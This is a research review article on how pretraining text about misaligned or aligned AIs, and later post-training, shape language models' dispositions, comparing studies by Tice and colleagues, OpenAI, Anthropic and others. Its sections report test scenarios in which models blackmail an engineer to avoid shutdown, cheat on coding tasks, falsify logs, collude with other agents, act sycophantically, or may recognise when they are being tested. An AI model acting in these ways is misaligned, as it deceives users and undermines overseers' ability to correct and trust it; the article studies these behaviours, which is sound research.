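The unfiltered model comes close to the invented "inherited" example. It differs from its own base by 4 points on the matched questions and less than 1 on the others, yet the pretraining contrast with the aligned-text model is about 29 points on both sets. The aligned-text model's lead over the filtered model also remained, at 10 and 13 points. Telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered all the rates but left the four models in the same order.

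This post-training was an easy test of persistence, because its safety data dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous information. Little of it concerned deception or the pursuit of power, which the questions are about. Ai2's own Olmo 3 7B, which had far more pretraining and a further stage of reinforcement learning, chose the misaligned action on 13.6 percent of the matched questions under the same prompt. That rate is about as low as the aligned-text model's, though Olmo 3 was trained on none of the synthetic documents. The other differences between Olmo 3 and the unfiltered model therefore had about as large an effect as the documents did.

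Before post-training, the model pretrained on extra misaligned text chose the misaligned action 6 points more often than the unfiltered model on the matched questions. After both models received identical post-training, it chose that action 14 points less often than the unfiltered model, which the hypothesis does not predict. The interaction between pretraining data and post-training is therefore about 20 points, larger than the gap between the base models and in the opposite direction.

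Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of text about bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, so post-training can target it more easily. Earlier research on toxic text found something similar. The documents may also have been instructive, since each one describes both options and discusses why the AI rejected one. But part of the reversal began before post-training. The model's rate fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned text stayed the same, and the researchers found no error in their set-up that would explain it. The model also got its concentrated practice with multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so its earlier answers may not have been very informative. There was only one training run of each kind, so the reversal could also be due to chance.

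### Does it matter when the model reads the text?

The same study also included late branches. Some models were trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, for about half a billion tokens. Others finished midtraining on ordinary text and were then trained on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. These are the rates on the matched questions, again with the "AI assistant" prompt after post-training.

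| Synthetic text and when the model read it | Base model (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered model) | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2 | 46.8 |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0 | 20.2 |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.9 | 14.4 |

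Rates of 67 and 73 percent are well above the 50 percent expected from indifference, and the rates on held-out questions were 60 and 68 percent. Text about misaligned AIs can therefore make a base model favour the misaligned answer, which the main comparison couldn't show. After post-training, the rates for these late branches are higher than the unfiltered model's, as the hypothesis predicts, but only by about 6 points. They are also close enough to 50 percent that the models may again be guessing.

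In base models, half a billion tokens at the end of pretraining had more effect than 5.5 billion spread over the whole run, unlike in the Pythia study of memorisation. Branching late in training can therefore exaggerate the effect of text that is normally scattered through the corpus. Post-training removed the advantage of late text, and of the three models trained on aligned text, the one trained on it throughout scored lowest after post-training.

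The models with an extra stage after midtraining have a separate confound, because they trained on a billion more tokens than the unfiltered model, at a learning rate that the researchers had raised again. Training another branch on a billion extra tokens of ordinary text would have shown how much of the change came from the additional training.

Tice and colleagues next asked whether the effect of post-training would wear off. Earlier work had suggested that models drift back toward their pretrained tendencies when someone trains them further, a property called alignment elasticity. The researchers fine-tuned the finished assistants on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, which have nothing to do with safety. The rates stayed about where post-training had left them, whatever the pretraining data. (Fine-tuning on harmful advice, by contrast, made all four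 main models broadly misaligned.)

The base models hardly differed on tests of the "Big Five" personality traits. They did differ on some darker traits, such as psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference. The researchers also tried other positive material in midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to feature a kind and steadfast AI companion. These stories improved the test scores far less than the documents modelled on the test questions did, perhaps because they contained too little information about AI for their length or were too unlike the questions. The held-out questions were new to the models, but they had the same author and format as the matched ones, and much the same subject. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a change in how a small model answers dilemmas of this type than of a broad disposition.

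### A test on a larger reasoning model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried the same documents on a model similar to the company's o4-mini reasoning model. After ordinary pretraining, they trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned documents. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

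On the two-option questions, the aligned-text model chose the aligned action most often of the three versions and the misaligned-text model least often, as expected. The gaps between versions were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three versions chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The researchers then used tests that look less like the documents. Seven were chat evaluations, including compliance with the company's written rules for its models, deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone who plans to replace it. The aligned-text and misaligned-text models scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned-text model did better on the blackmail scenario, and the misaligned-text model did better on a benchmark of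 difficult moral trade-offs. Both matched or beat the untreated model on all seven.

The three models did not rank consistently on agentic evaluations, in which a model carries out a task over several steps. Some evaluations gave the model chances to break rules covertly, and others included coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The aligned-text model was the best of the three at refusing to collude with another agent or falsify a log, but the worst on a task about verifying a long document. Averaged over all the agentic tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

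### Why the experiment needs text of opposite content

On every chat test, the aligned-text and misaligned-text models both did at least as well as the untreated model. Their added documents covered the same subject in the same style and quantity, but the AIs behaved well in one set and badly in the other. An improvement that follows both kinds of document can't be due to the good example set in one of them. If OpenAI had not trained the misaligned-text model, the chat results would have looked like a modest success for aligned text.

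The researchers guess that either kind of document makes alignment failures more salient to the model, so it picks up good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. They also mention the less welcome possibility that a model trained on many documents about AI safety experiments is simply better at noticing when it is in one.

A little arithmetic separates the two influences. Let U, A and M be the misaligned rates of the untreated, aligned-text and misaligned-text models. If exposure to the topic shifts both treated models equally, and the direction of the content shifts them by equal amounts in opposite directions, then

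- Effect of exposure = (A + M)/2 − U
- Effect of direction = (A − M)/2 for aligned text, and the reverse for misaligned text

For the main models of Tice and colleagues after post-training, U is 41.0, A is 12.4 and M is 26.8 on the matched questions. By this calculation, exposure lowers the rate by 21 points and direction lowers it by only 7. Aligned text lowered the rate by 29 points, but misaligned text also lowered it, by 14. The headline contrast between the aligned-text and unfiltered assistants therefore can't all be evidence that models imitate the AIs they read about.

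The models trained on the documents after midtraining are better evidence for imitation. For them, the same calculation gives about 10 points for exposure and 17 for direction. Their rates also lie on opposite sides of the unfiltered model's rate, which exposure alone can't explain.

The shifts were assumed to be equal and opposite only for convenience. If a corpus is already full of stories about rogue AIs, adding more may have little effect, while stories about conscientious AIs are rarer. Neutral text on the same topic would help to check this. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, included such text in a related experiment about how models see their users. They generated four matched sets of documents from 1,625 scenarios of people using AI assistants. Depending on the set, the users mostly want to help others, exploit others, advance themselves legitimately, or just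 finish the task. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, three times on each set.

The models trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other models. All four sets of documents concern the same tasks and settings, so the topic can't explain the difference. When Kumar and colleagues trained on the misaligned-AI documents instead, the resulting beliefs and behaviour were different. Text about users and text about AIs thus seem to have distinct effects, at least when no further training follows.

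### Which difference explains the disagreement?

On the two-option questions, the effect went in the same direction in both experiments. But it was much weaker in the larger model, and it disappeared on the other tests. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain this.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion in the late branches | About 0.34 billion tokens |
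| When the model read it | Throughout, in midtraining, or just after it | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Other text mixed in | Yes | No |
| Post-training | Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, with some safety data | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety data |
| Tests | Two-option questions and personality tests | The same questions, plus chat and agentic evaluations |

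Timing is an unlikely explanation, because the late branches of the smaller model also showed strong effects. Quantity isn't a very convincing explanation either, because the small models' rates of misaligned choices settled early in midtraining, after a fraction of the half-billion synthetic tokens. But OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that a larger model trained on far more ordinary text might still need more synthetic tokens.

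Midtraining documents can affect the choices of even large models. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs, and wrote one corpus about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules and another about dispatchers who minimise cost. After training a control model on unrelated text, they fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest cost point to the same crew. In later tests where the two conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time after midtraining on the charter corpus, and chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time after midtraining on the cost corpus. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had already found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different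 values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand.

Results vary erratically with model size, though. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used midtraining documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context. This limited how far the effects of later training on harmful advice spread in a model with 120 billion parameters, but did not reliably do so in models of 30 billion and 550 billion from the same family. The team, which includes both Tice and Korbak, suspects that the method is sensitive to training settings. The original study and OpenAI's differ in many settings, so their results could disagree for that reason alone.

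The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that what developers reward in post-training matters far more than what the model read in pretraining, and will matter even more as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of the computation. It cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model trained on documents about Claude cheating on its tasks became more likely to cheat than one trained on documents about Claude never cheating. But every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour, rather than just the format of its answers, greatly reduced the cheating.

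The trading experiment gives this argument some support. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the charter-trained model's rate of following the charter dropped from 90 to 13 percent. Using a different model, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. Having read about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percent with supervised fine-tuning and by only 8 percent with reinforcement learning, when the model answered without reasoning first. When it did reason, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Most of these results come from a single run per condition, and choices in a made-up trading world are very different from questions about shutdown.

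Reinforcement learning doesn't always erase the effect. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in a test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the improvement in alignment lasted through reinforcement learning. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations, so the benefit spread further than in OpenAI's experiment. Perhaps explaining an AI's principles and character helps more than describing its choices in one scenario after another. But Kutasov and colleagues compared their story-trained models with a baseline trained without the documents, not with a model trained on stories about AIs behaving badly. OpenAI's misaligned-text model also improved on blackmail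 relative to its baseline, so some of Anthropic's gain could likewise come from exposure to text about AI.

The choice of tests probably explains most of the disagreement that remains. The original study's models were too small to handle realistic chat or agentic tests, so it never ran them. Its effects might have faded on those tests, as OpenAI's did. None of the later studies pretrained models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI, so nobody has checked this with the original design at a larger scale.

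In two of the later experiments, models' statements differed greatly from their choices. In the trading world, the charter-trained models with and without the 164 contrary examples endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, although one followed it 90 percent of the time and the other 13 percent. Kumar and colleagues had their models play a game in which a player can send money to a partner, who receives triple the amount and may return some of it. When the partner was a user of AI assistants with a record of ten generous exchanges, models trained on text about exploitative users and models trained on text about helpful users predicted almost the same return, around $15 if they sent the full $10. Yet the models trained on text about exploitative users sent $3.70 on average, while the others sent about $8.60.

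## Can fine-tuned behaviour be traced to pretraining rather than to fine-tuning?

Few research groups can afford to pretrain a variant of a model, but many can fine-tune existing models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models and fine-tuned each on the same two instruction datasets (collections of example requests and answers). Comparing assistants that share a pretrained model shows the effect of the instruction data, and comparing those that share instruction data shows the effect of the pretrained model. Itzhak and colleagues call this factorial design cross-tuning.

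The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's older T5-11B, on each of two datasets. Tulu-2 is a curated set of conversations that the developers of OLMo had used to fine-tune it. Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks, and Google had used it for T5. The researchers trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 12 models. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains a set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

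### Scoring cognitive biases

Itzhak and colleagues tested for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. They tested for 30 of these using an existing benchmark with 200 management scenarios per bias, each in five versions. Every test pairs a neutral control prompt with a treatment prompt that adds something irrelevant.

Anchoring, for example, is the tendency to drift toward a number one has just seen. The control prompt asks a manager what percentage of some testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 percent. In simplified form, the score is

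Bias score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) / (the larger of the two)

where k is 1 or −1, whichever makes a positive score mean the bias that people usually show. A high anchor should raise the answer, so here k is −1. If a model answers 50 percent to the control prompt and 70 percent to the treatment prompt (invented figures), its score is −1 × (50 − 70)/70, or about 0.29. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no systematic bias.

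For the other two biases, the score is the difference in how often the model picks a particular option. One is belief bias, or judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. The table gives scores, averaged over the three seeds, for belief bias on valid arguments and for loss aversion, or giving losses more weight than equal gains.

| Average score | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
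|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias depends on the pretrained model. Replacing OLMo with T5 raises the score by 0.28 with one instruction dataset and 0.33 with the other, while changing the dataset has little effect. Loss aversion depends instead on the instruction data. Replacing Flan with Tulu-2 raises the score by 0.28 in OLMo and 0.19 in T5, and the two pretrained models score about the same.

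Belief bias is also a real case that resembles the invented "amplified" example. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, neither of them significantly different from zero. An auditor who compared either assistant with its own base model would have credited the whole score to fine-tuning, although identical data pushed the two models in opposite directions. (A base model can also score near zero because it doesn't understand what the question wants.)

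### Do models group by pretraining or by instruction data?

To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a vector, a point in 32-dimensional space, so that models with similar biases lie close together. They also made a more detailed vector for each model, with 6,000 scores, one for each scenario of the 30 benchmark biases.

They then sorted the models into two groups, once by pretrained model and once by instruction data, and measured which sorting gave tighter and better separated groups. One of their measures, the silhouette score, compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It is 1 for two tight, distant clusters and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. For comparison, they also sorted the models at random and with k-means, an algorithm that finds groups without using labels.

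| Sorting | Silhouette, 32 scores | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette, 6,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.006 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.034 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.066 |
| k-means | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 | 0.052 |

Grouping the fine-tuned models by pretrained model gave better clusters than grouping them by instruction data on every measure. When k-means was run on the 6,000 scores, its clusters matched the pretrained models with only two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction data makes smaller adjustments.

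They checked this on six assistants that other groups had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another collection of conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when grouping by pretrained model and 0.014 when grouping by instruction data. These models were fully fine-tuned, so the result doesn't depend on LoRA. But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even the best split would come up by chance one time in ten.

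### How much does the pretrained model explain?

The word "mainly" overstates the main result. A silhouette score of 0.1 means the groups overlap heavily. On the 32 scores, two models fine-tuned from different pretrained models were on average only 12 percent further apart than two fine-tuned from the same one.

Itzhak and colleagues list every model's scores, so we can divide up the variation among the 12 models (the squared differences from the average, summed over all the biases). The pretrained model accounts for about 20 percent of it, the instruction data for 13 percent and the interaction between them for 11 percent. The other 56 percent is variation between models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. With that much noise, each of the first three would account for about 7 percent even if it had no effect. The pretrained model therefore mattered more than the instruction data,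 but the seed mattered more than either. The three copies of OLMo trained on Tulu-2, for example, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

The researchers averaged over seeds to reduce this noise and compared the results with those of the developers' fine-tuned models. The correlations were moderate (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). On belief bias, Google's version of T5 scored 0.50, while the retrained copies averaged 0.10. LoRA and the smaller Flan dataset may therefore have weakened the effect of instruction data in the main experiment.

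### What would isolate the corpus?

Even a large effect of the pretrained model wouldn't show that its training text was responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in other ways. OLMo was pretrained to predict the next token, and T5 to fill in missing passages. T5 also has a separate component that processes the whole input before the model generates any output, and it has 11 billion parameters to OLMo's 7 billion. The fine-tuning differed too, because the researchers kept each original model's settings. OLMo trained for about 5,500 steps on batches of 128 examples, and T5 for about 16,000 steps on batches of 64. "Pretraining" in their conclusion therefore means the whole pretrained model and the fine-tuning settings that came with it. Llama2 and Mistral are more alike, but they too come from different developers with different corpora and training recipes.

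To isolate the corpus, a researcher could keep the factorial design but use a model and its pretraining variant in place of OLMo and T5, with the same fine-tuning settings for both. If F1 and F2 are the two instruction datasets, the average effect of the corpus is

½ [B(P,F1) − B(P′,F1)] + ½ [B(P,F2) − B(P′,F2)]

which is the mean of two pretraining contrasts. If the contrasts differ, the effect of the corpus depends on the fine-tuning that follows. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that differ only in text about AI supply one such contrast, but a second post-training recipe would show whether it holds more widely. The researcher would also need several pretraining seeds for each corpus. Twelve fine-tuned models made from two pretrained ones are still only two samples of pretraining.

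Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining on different corpora but rejected it as too expensive, though it is feasible with very small models. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems set in everyday contexts, such as a zoo or a school. They varied how often one context appeared in pretraining, always in its simplest problems, and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, half of it in that context. Models failed to learn the context's harder problems when it made up 0.1 percent or less of their pretraining data, but succeeded when it made up 1 percent. The effect of post-training clearly depended on the pretraining corpus, though this result concerns a capability rather than a disposition.

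### Does post-training create behaviour or bring it out?

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable assistant by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while post-training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Critics replied that on many tasks, models keep improving when fine-tuned on far more than 1,000 examples.

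*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* makes the claim measurable by counting how much added information (as a prompt, training examples or extra weights) a model needs to reach a given score. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on school mathematics. After post-training, adding more than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The pretrained model could therefore already be adapted to reach that score, and post-training greatly reduced the information needed to get good performance. But post-training also raised the best score. SmolLM3's rose from 58 to 83 percent, though its post-training data included practice problems for the same test, which may explain part of the gain.

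This debate is mostly about capabilities, and dispositions need a different standard. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between raising the probability of behaviours a model can already reach and expanding the set of behaviours it can reach. A base model can already produce flattery, bluntness or hostility in a suitable context, so in that sense post-training rarely creates them. But a disposition depends on how likely a behaviour is. If post-training raises the rate of flattery from 5 to 30 percent, it has given the model a disposition, even though the model could already flatter.

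In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, fine-tuned behaviour depends on both stages, because the pretraining corpus limits which characters are available and post-training strongly influences which one users meet.

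Fine-tuning data can strongly influence that choice. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also used a crossed design. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on each of two datasets, then asked the models about contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Models trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became more neutral, while those trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, more often took a supportive stance. For the smallest Llama model, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, compared with 1 point for Alpaca.

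The cross-tuning experiment measured something different, so its apparently opposite result doesn't contradict this one. Here, about 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive, so the models had direct examples to copy. Instruction datasets probably contain far fewer examples related to anchoring or belief bias, so the pretrained model can have more influence on those behaviours. Bhatia and colleagues also left the contribution of pretraining to future work.

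Google DeepMind found that filtering out the fine-tuning examples that show a trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove the trait. Traits that remain after filtering could come from pretraining, but the examples left in the data could also teach them indirectly.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues such as "I think the answer is C" to multiple-choice questions. In four of five model families, for every 100 times the post-trained model abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one, the base model did so fewer than four times. In OLMo 2 7B, the rate of switching to the suggested answer rose from 5.3 to 57.7 percent with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that post-training was largely responsible for this behaviour.

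Three of them revised this a few months later in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). They found that most base models can barely answer questions in chat format, so they have few correct answers to abandon when given a misleading cue. In plain text, base models often gave in to these cues, and post-training significantly lowered the rate in four of six models. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading cue, a Llama base model gave in as often in chat format as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

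The internal mechanism also seems to come from pretraining. *Many Biases, One Circuit* identified the attention heads most involved, which are parts of the network that move information between tokens, and copied the base model's weights for them into post-trained models. Those models then gave in about as often as before. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) likewise found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B already has the heads that carry a user's opinion, but the strongest had more than twice the effect after post-training. The post-training recipe also matters. Meta and Ai2 both post-trained that same base model, and a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's assistant than in Ai2's Tulu 3.

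Post-training can also change how a model uses information it already has. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions. In every model, the classifiers could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly, yet several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them. Laubrock also added 2,000 labelled examples of human and AI-written news to a fine-tuning dataset. The model became better at recognising AI-written newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgements of chat messages were reversed.

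Behaviours that persist across situations best fit the definition of a disposition, and they may owe more to pretraining. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices and then put each question into 30 everyday scenarios. Asked for a random popular butterfly, the fine-tuned model always said "Monarch", and it gave the same answer in 93 percent of the scenarios. It mostly stopped choosing 42, its usual random number, when the question changed.

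Preferences that survived rewording covered 9.8 percent of the questions in the base model, 10.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 12.6 percent after reinforcement learning. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0 to 25.0 and then 38.9 percent. The fine-tuned model's most persistent answers matched the base model's favourite 62 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the least persistent. A match doesn't prove that a preference came from pretraining, though. For example, the monarch butterfly is so well known that a model could learn to prefer it from either pretraining or fine-tuning data.

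## Can a pretraining difference stay hidden until further training?

Like the invented assistants, real models can begin to differ only after fine-tuning. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found this in how models refuse harmful requests. They took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B from early in its training, after 49 billion tokens, and made six branches. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, about 1 percent of the earlier training, and ended its pretraining there. Two branches got web text, selected by different filters. The other four got mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI systems ought to behave, and safety text, which consists of harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and critiques or corrections of those drafts.

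All six branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which teach a model to refuse. The last stage was direct preference optimization on 60,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rewards helpfulness and isn't aimed at safety. To measure its side effect on refusals, the researchers define

Refusal erosion = refusal rate before the last stage − refusal rate after it

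The table compares the safety-text branch with the first web-text branch. The rates are averages over three sets of harmful requests and three runs of post-training.

| Harmful requests refused (%) | Web text | Safety text | Safety minus web |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 89.5 | 88.2 | −1.3 |
| After preference optimization | 57.3 | 64.2 | +6.9 |
| Refusal erosion | 32.2 | 24.0 | −8.2 |

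An auditor who tested both models after supervised fine-tuning would have found that the web-text model refused more often, by one percentage point. Both models had learned to refuse from the same fine-tuning examples, but the safety text made refusal more resistant to further training. This result also holds when measured in odds, which fell about sixfold in the web-text model and about fourfold in the other.

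Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with one of ten stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry". This method is crude, but a trained classifier that labels answers by their meaning agreed with it 97 to 99 percent of the time and gave a similar gap.

The models' equal scores before the last stage are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. Both score about 25 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which is no better than guessing. A joint test of all six branches' refusal rates at that point (F = 3.3) also just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. For the pair in the table, though, the web-text model started slightly ahead, so the initial difference can't explain why it lost more.

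### Which text protects refusals, and when?

The text about how AI should behave contains more stock refusal phrases than the safety text, but it gave little protection overall, so the safety-text model was probably not just repeating phrases from its last training data. Mathematics and the second kind of web text didn't help either. The synthetic educational text counts against the claim that safety text is special. It has nothing to do with safety, but its branch ended with a refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety-text branch's. Lu and colleagues call the educational text's effect partial because it was strong on one set of requests and weak on another.

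The position of the safety text mattered as much as its content. The researchers trained two more branches on the safety text and the second kind of web text, in opposite orders. The average drop was 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first. Another 500 million tokens of web text were enough to undo the protection, so safety text scattered through a corpus might not protect a model at all.

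They also repeated the main comparison with other kinds of further training. In two experiments, they used reinforcement learning to teach the models arithmetic. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the other was to combine several numbers to reach a target. The two models learned each task equally well, and the training neither rewarded nor punished refusals.

| Model and further training | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Gap |
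|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, UltraFeedback preferences | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B, human votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B, reaching a target number | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback preferences | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

The four OLMo rows reuse the same two pretrained branches, so they show that the result doesn't depend on one particular kind of later training. The Pythia row is a separate test of the text's effect, but the comparison is less clean because the safety-text model started 4.7 points lower. The three runs behind each figure repeat only the post-training, so they don't show how much two branches would differ if both had finished pretraining on the same kind of text.

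The protection shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of pretraining. It was 9.1 points at the original checkpoint (on prompts that include some overlap with the safety text), 3.0 at a checkpoint with 504 billion tokens, and about 0.5 at one with 4 trillion. The 3.0-point result varied too much between runs to be distinguishable from zero. At the early checkpoint, 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none.

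Developers usually end pretraining on more text than this. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about 1.7 percent of the size of its main pretraining stage, which is a larger share than the one that worked in these experiments. But midtraining mixes many kinds of text, and these experiments tested one kind at a time on very small models.

The safety text also made the OLMo model refuse more requests that look risky but are harmless. A classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. On tests of sycophancy and personality, the ranking of the branches depended on how the researchers scored the tests. The experiment therefore shows that one habit became more durable, but it doesn't show a general disposition to be safe.

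### Do models drift back toward their pretrained behaviour?

The models learned to refuse only after pretraining, so their lost refusals look a little like alignment elasticity, the drift back toward pretrained behaviour that Jiaming Ji and colleagues reported in 2025. But new training can also weaken a learned behaviour by interfering with it, without moving the model toward any particular behaviour.

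To distinguish the two, researchers need models whose pretraining encourages different dispositions, such as models pretrained on different text about AI. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned assistants made from such models on harmless data and saw no drift back toward the dispositions from pretraining.

This test is weaker than it seems, because three of the four main assistants were already within 4 points of their base models on the matched questions and could hardly drift any closer. Only the model with added misaligned text, whose rate had fallen by 24 points in post-training, had much room to drift back. According to Tice and colleagues, the earlier work also suggests that the effects of pretraining grow with model size and the amount of data, so larger models could behave differently.

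### Toxic text that made correction easier

A pretraining difference can also reverse during post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, to some of the corpora, up to a quarter of the total. They trained two models per mixture and scored the toxicity of each model's output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

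| Toxicity score | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| After preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The base model trained on some 4chan text was, as expected, more toxic than the one trained on clean data. After supervised fine-tuning it was slightly less toxic than the clean model, and after preference optimization it was much less toxic. On the first set of prompts, post-training lowered its toxicity score by 22 points and the clean model's by less than 3. An auditor choosing data for a polite assistant by comparing only the base models would have picked the clean data, which produced the more toxic assistant.

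Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model needs examples of toxic language to represent toxicity separately from other things. In a toy model with more features than internal dimensions, a rare feature overlapped heavily with others and became more distinct as they added data about it. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations recognised toxic text slightly but significantly better when the corpus included 4chan. A more distinct feature should be easier to suppress without damaging anything else. The benefit had a limit, since toxicity after post-training was higher with 20 percent 4chan text than with 10 or 15 percent.

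The experiment doesn't isolate toxicity, though. The researchers kept the amount of clean text constant and added 4chan posts to it, so the models with more toxic text were also trained for longer and on more informal conversation. Adding the same number of posts from a politer forum would have shown whether the toxicity mattered.

Tice and colleagues cite the result as a possible explanation for the reversal in their misaligned-text model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data sources and safety measures fixed and varied when the measures began. With ordinary text generation, starting them 20 to 60 percent of the way through pretraining often produced the most robust models. The advantage was clearest after fine-tuning on harmless data, so further training partly revealed this difference too.

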